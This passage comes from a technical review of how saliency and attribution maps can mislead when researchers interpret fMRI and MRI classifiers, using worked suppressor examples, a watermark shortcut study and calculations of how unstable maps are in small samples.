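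Let s be 1 for patients and −1 for controls, in equal numbers, and let d have a standard deviation of 2. A classifier that uses x₁ alone is right 69% of the time, one that uses x₂ alone is right 50% of the time, and one that uses the difference between them is always right. Deleting x₂ would therefore make the predictions much less accurate, so a map that is faithful by the usual definition has to highlight x₂. It would be a mistake to conclude from the map that the disease affects x₂.

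All the gradient methods give x₂ substantial importance here. SmoothGrad assigns the two features 1 and −1 for every person. For a patient with d = 3, the features are 4 and 3, and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero assigns them 4 and −3. This matters for the depression classifier in the travelling-volunteer study, which subtracted connections so that differences between people cancelled out. Some of its connections may have large weights because they track those differences rather than because depression alters them.

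For linear models there is a correction. Instead of the weights w, the researcher reports the pattern

a = Σ_x w,

where Σ_x is the covariance matrix of the features. (With a single output, the full formula also divides by the variance of the output, which doesn't change the relative sizes.) In the example, the variance of s is 1 and that of d is 4, so

Σ_x = [5 4; 4 4], w = [1; −1], a = [5 − 4; 4 − 4] = [1; 0].

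Each entry of the pattern is the covariance between one feature and the model's output, so the pattern shows which features vary with the prediction and leaves out the suppressor.

The correction has limits, especially in a small study. If a linear model's outputs match the training labels exactly, their covariance with each feature equals that feature's covariance with the diagnosis, so the pattern is just the difference between the average patient and the average control. This pattern is the same for every model that fits perfectly, so it can't show how any particular one works, and it includes all the chance differences in the sample. A feature with zero weight can also appear in the pattern if it is correlated with features the model uses. If site predicts diagnosis, features that differ between sites will appear too.

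Deep networks are harder to correct, because the role of a feature can change from one scan to another. Gjølbye and colleagues give a non-linear example with two signals:

x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d, x₃ = d.

A person is a patient if s₁ and s₂ have the same sign. The best classifier calculates (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃) = s₁s₂. Its gradient with respect to x₃ is s₁ − s₂, which is almost never zero even though x₃ is only noise. PatternLocal fits a linear model to the network's behaviour around one scan, then applies the pattern correction using similar scans. In this example, it reduces the importance of x₃ to zero. It also beat other mapping methods in most tests on artificial images, but simple edge detection did as well or better when shapes could appear anywhere on a smooth background. PatternLocal needs many training scans similar to the one being explained, which a study of 40 people lacks.

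Another option is to remove the correlations between features before training, since suppression depends on them. Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, tested five ways of doing so with 16 mapping methods on artificial images of 8 by 8 pixels. The three best made the maps nearly as accurate as they were on uncorrelated backgrounds, but the benefit varied between mapping methods and networks. These techniques require estimates of the correlations between features, and 40 scans are far too few to estimate them for 79,800 connections.

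### Maps that follow the image instead of the network

A map may also depend more on the scan than on the network. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues tested this in *Feature salience* (2026) by training networks on three versions of 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. In one version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, which the networks could use as a shortcut. In another, half of each had the watermark, and in the third, none did.

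The first group of networks learned the shortcut. Their AUC was 0.92 on test photographs with the same imbalance, and 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in photographs of cats and dogs. The AUC of the other two groups fell little or not at all when the watermarks changed. If maps reveal shortcuts, the watermark should be far more prominent in the first group's maps.

The watermark was prominent in the maps in all three cases. With five common methods, including integrated gradients and two versions of relevance propagation, the watermarked area received about twice the average importance whenever the test photograph had a watermark. The watermark's presence explained 45 to 67% of the variation in that area's importance. Only 2 to 3% was explained by whether the network had learned the watermark as a shortcut or had been trained on photographs where it appeared equally often on cats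 and dogs.

Some of the importance the maps assign to the watermark may reflect its real effect on the networks' decisions. A network trained on photographs with watermarks on both animals may use them as suppressors, to recover the fur underneath. A network trained without watermarks may respond to one as an unfamiliar feature, and the AUC of those networks did drop slightly, from 0.90 to 0.87, when half the test photographs had a watermark. But a researcher looking for shortcuts would see much the same map whether or not the network had learned one.

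The coding of brightness also mattered. The researchers reversed it so that dark pixels had the larger numbers, which left the information in the photographs unchanged. But in three of the five methods, the watermark generally no longer stood out, and it often received less importance than the same area without a watermark. This result is unsurprising for integrated gradients, which multiplies by the distance from the baseline. The equivalent in fMRI would be a map that highlights moments of large signal, such as a sudden head movement, regardless of which network it is explaining.

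The watermark study did not include SmoothGrad, GradCAM or brain scans. The structural benchmark suggests that SmoothGrad is less prone to highlighting structures just because they are bright or sharp-edged. Siegel and colleagues used the same kind of scan for all their anatomical targets, so a method that only traced such structures would have highlighted the same places every time. SmoothGrad found eight different targets, several of them with low contrast, at least 99% of the time. Relevance propagation behaved more like the methods in the watermark study, with its maps concentrating importance around the ventricles.

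### Agreement between methods, seeds and samples

Different methods can produce opposite results for the same network. Siegel and colleagues trained a network to estimate age from structural scans, then compared maps for 142 people with multiple sclerosis and matched controls. The disease often enlarges the ventricles, which also grow with age. In maps from relevance propagation and GradCAM, the ventricles raised the estimated age more in patients than in controls, but in maps from SmoothGrad and two related methods, they raised it less. The first result suggests that the network treated the effects of the disease as ageing, while the second suggests that it had learned to discount those effects.

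The methods split into the same two groups when the researchers retrained the network from different random starting weights, so the disagreement was not specific to one training run. A team using only relevance propagation could therefore repeat its analysis, get the same map and wrongly take that as confirmation.

There is less evidence for small fMRI samples. Rahman and colleagues describe their maps as stable but don't measure how closely maps from different folds or seeds agreed. Ding, Dan and colleagues (2024) benchmarked 13 networks on 34,887 fMRI samples in *Machine Learning on Dynamic Functional Connectivity*, and remark that discoveries are often inconsistent between leading models.

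A rough calculation shows how unstable maps from small samples could be. Take the simple classifier from the section on theory, which weights each of 79,800 independent features by the difference it observes between patients and controls. If two laboratories each train it on their own *n* people, the correlation between their two sets of weights is approximately

S / (S + d/n),

where d is the number of features and S is the total signal, as before.

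| Features that truly differ | People in each sample | Accuracy on new people | Correlation between the two sets of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 56% | 0.003 |
| 500 | 40 | 76% | 0.02 |
| 2,000 | 40 | 99.7% | 0.06 |
| 100 | 4,000 | 89% | 0.24 |

Accurate predictions do not guarantee a reproducible map. In the third row, both classifiers are almost always right, yet their weights are nearly unrelated. The predictions are accurate because small contributions from 2,000 features add up, while the noise in the other features largely cancels out. A map shows each feature separately, so the noise remains visible. Real features overlap, and averaging importance over whole brain regions would make the maps more alike.

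Agreement between cross-validation folds is much easier to achieve because the training sets overlap. In five-fold cross-validation with 40 people, each training set has 32 people, and any two share 24 of them. For the same classifier, the weights from two folds would have a correlation of about 24/32 = 0.75 even if every feature were noise. With ten folds, the correlation would be about 0.89. Agreement between runs with different random seeds can mislead in the same way, because every run uses the same 40 people and can fit the same chance patterns. A more demanding test is to train on two groups with no people in common, ideally from different hospitals, and report the correlation between the maps. In a study of 40 people, that leaves only 20 per group, so the test is most useful where several studies of the same disease exist.

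### Why agreement with the literature is weak evidence

Researchers often defend a map by pointing out that earlier studies linked the same regions to the disorder. Rahman and colleagues, for example, calculated connectivity from the most salient 5% of each patient's data. In autism, the strongest connections were mostly within groups of related brain networks, in the cerebellum, sensorimotor areas and deep brain structures. In schizophrenia they were widespread, and in Alzheimer's disease they mainly involved visual and cognitive areas. The researchers cite an earlier study for each pattern and consider the maps consistent with existing knowledge.

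Studies of these conditions are so numerous and varied that a researcher can find some support for many different maps, particularly by looking for matching studies after seeing the result. A widespread pattern is especially easy to match. Rahman and colleagues also found that connectivity calculated from the salient 5% of the scan resembled connectivity from the full scan. Some of the patterns may therefore reflect normal brain organisation, or age differences between the three datasets, whose participants' average ages were about 17, 38 and 68.

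Earlier studies can also share a shortcut with the new one. If patients with a certain condition tend to move more during scans, many studies may find differences in the regions that movement affects, and a network that relies on movement will highlight those same regions. Lesions raise a different problem because they stand out from the surrounding tissue. A method that merely traces prominent structures would produce a medically convincing map of them, regardless of what the network had learned.

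A comparison with expected regions is more informative if the researcher lists those regions in advance and calculates how many would match by chance. Siegel and colleagues did something similar for their age task, taking 17 structures from earlier research on ageing and counting how many were among the 17 highest-scoring of 101 regions in each person's map. A random ranking would match about three. SmoothGrad's maps overlapped strongly with the list, but the researchers call this a check of plausibility, not proof. Most psychiatric conditions have no list that is as well established, and a network that relied on a previously unknown effect of the disease would score badly on any list drawn from earlier work.
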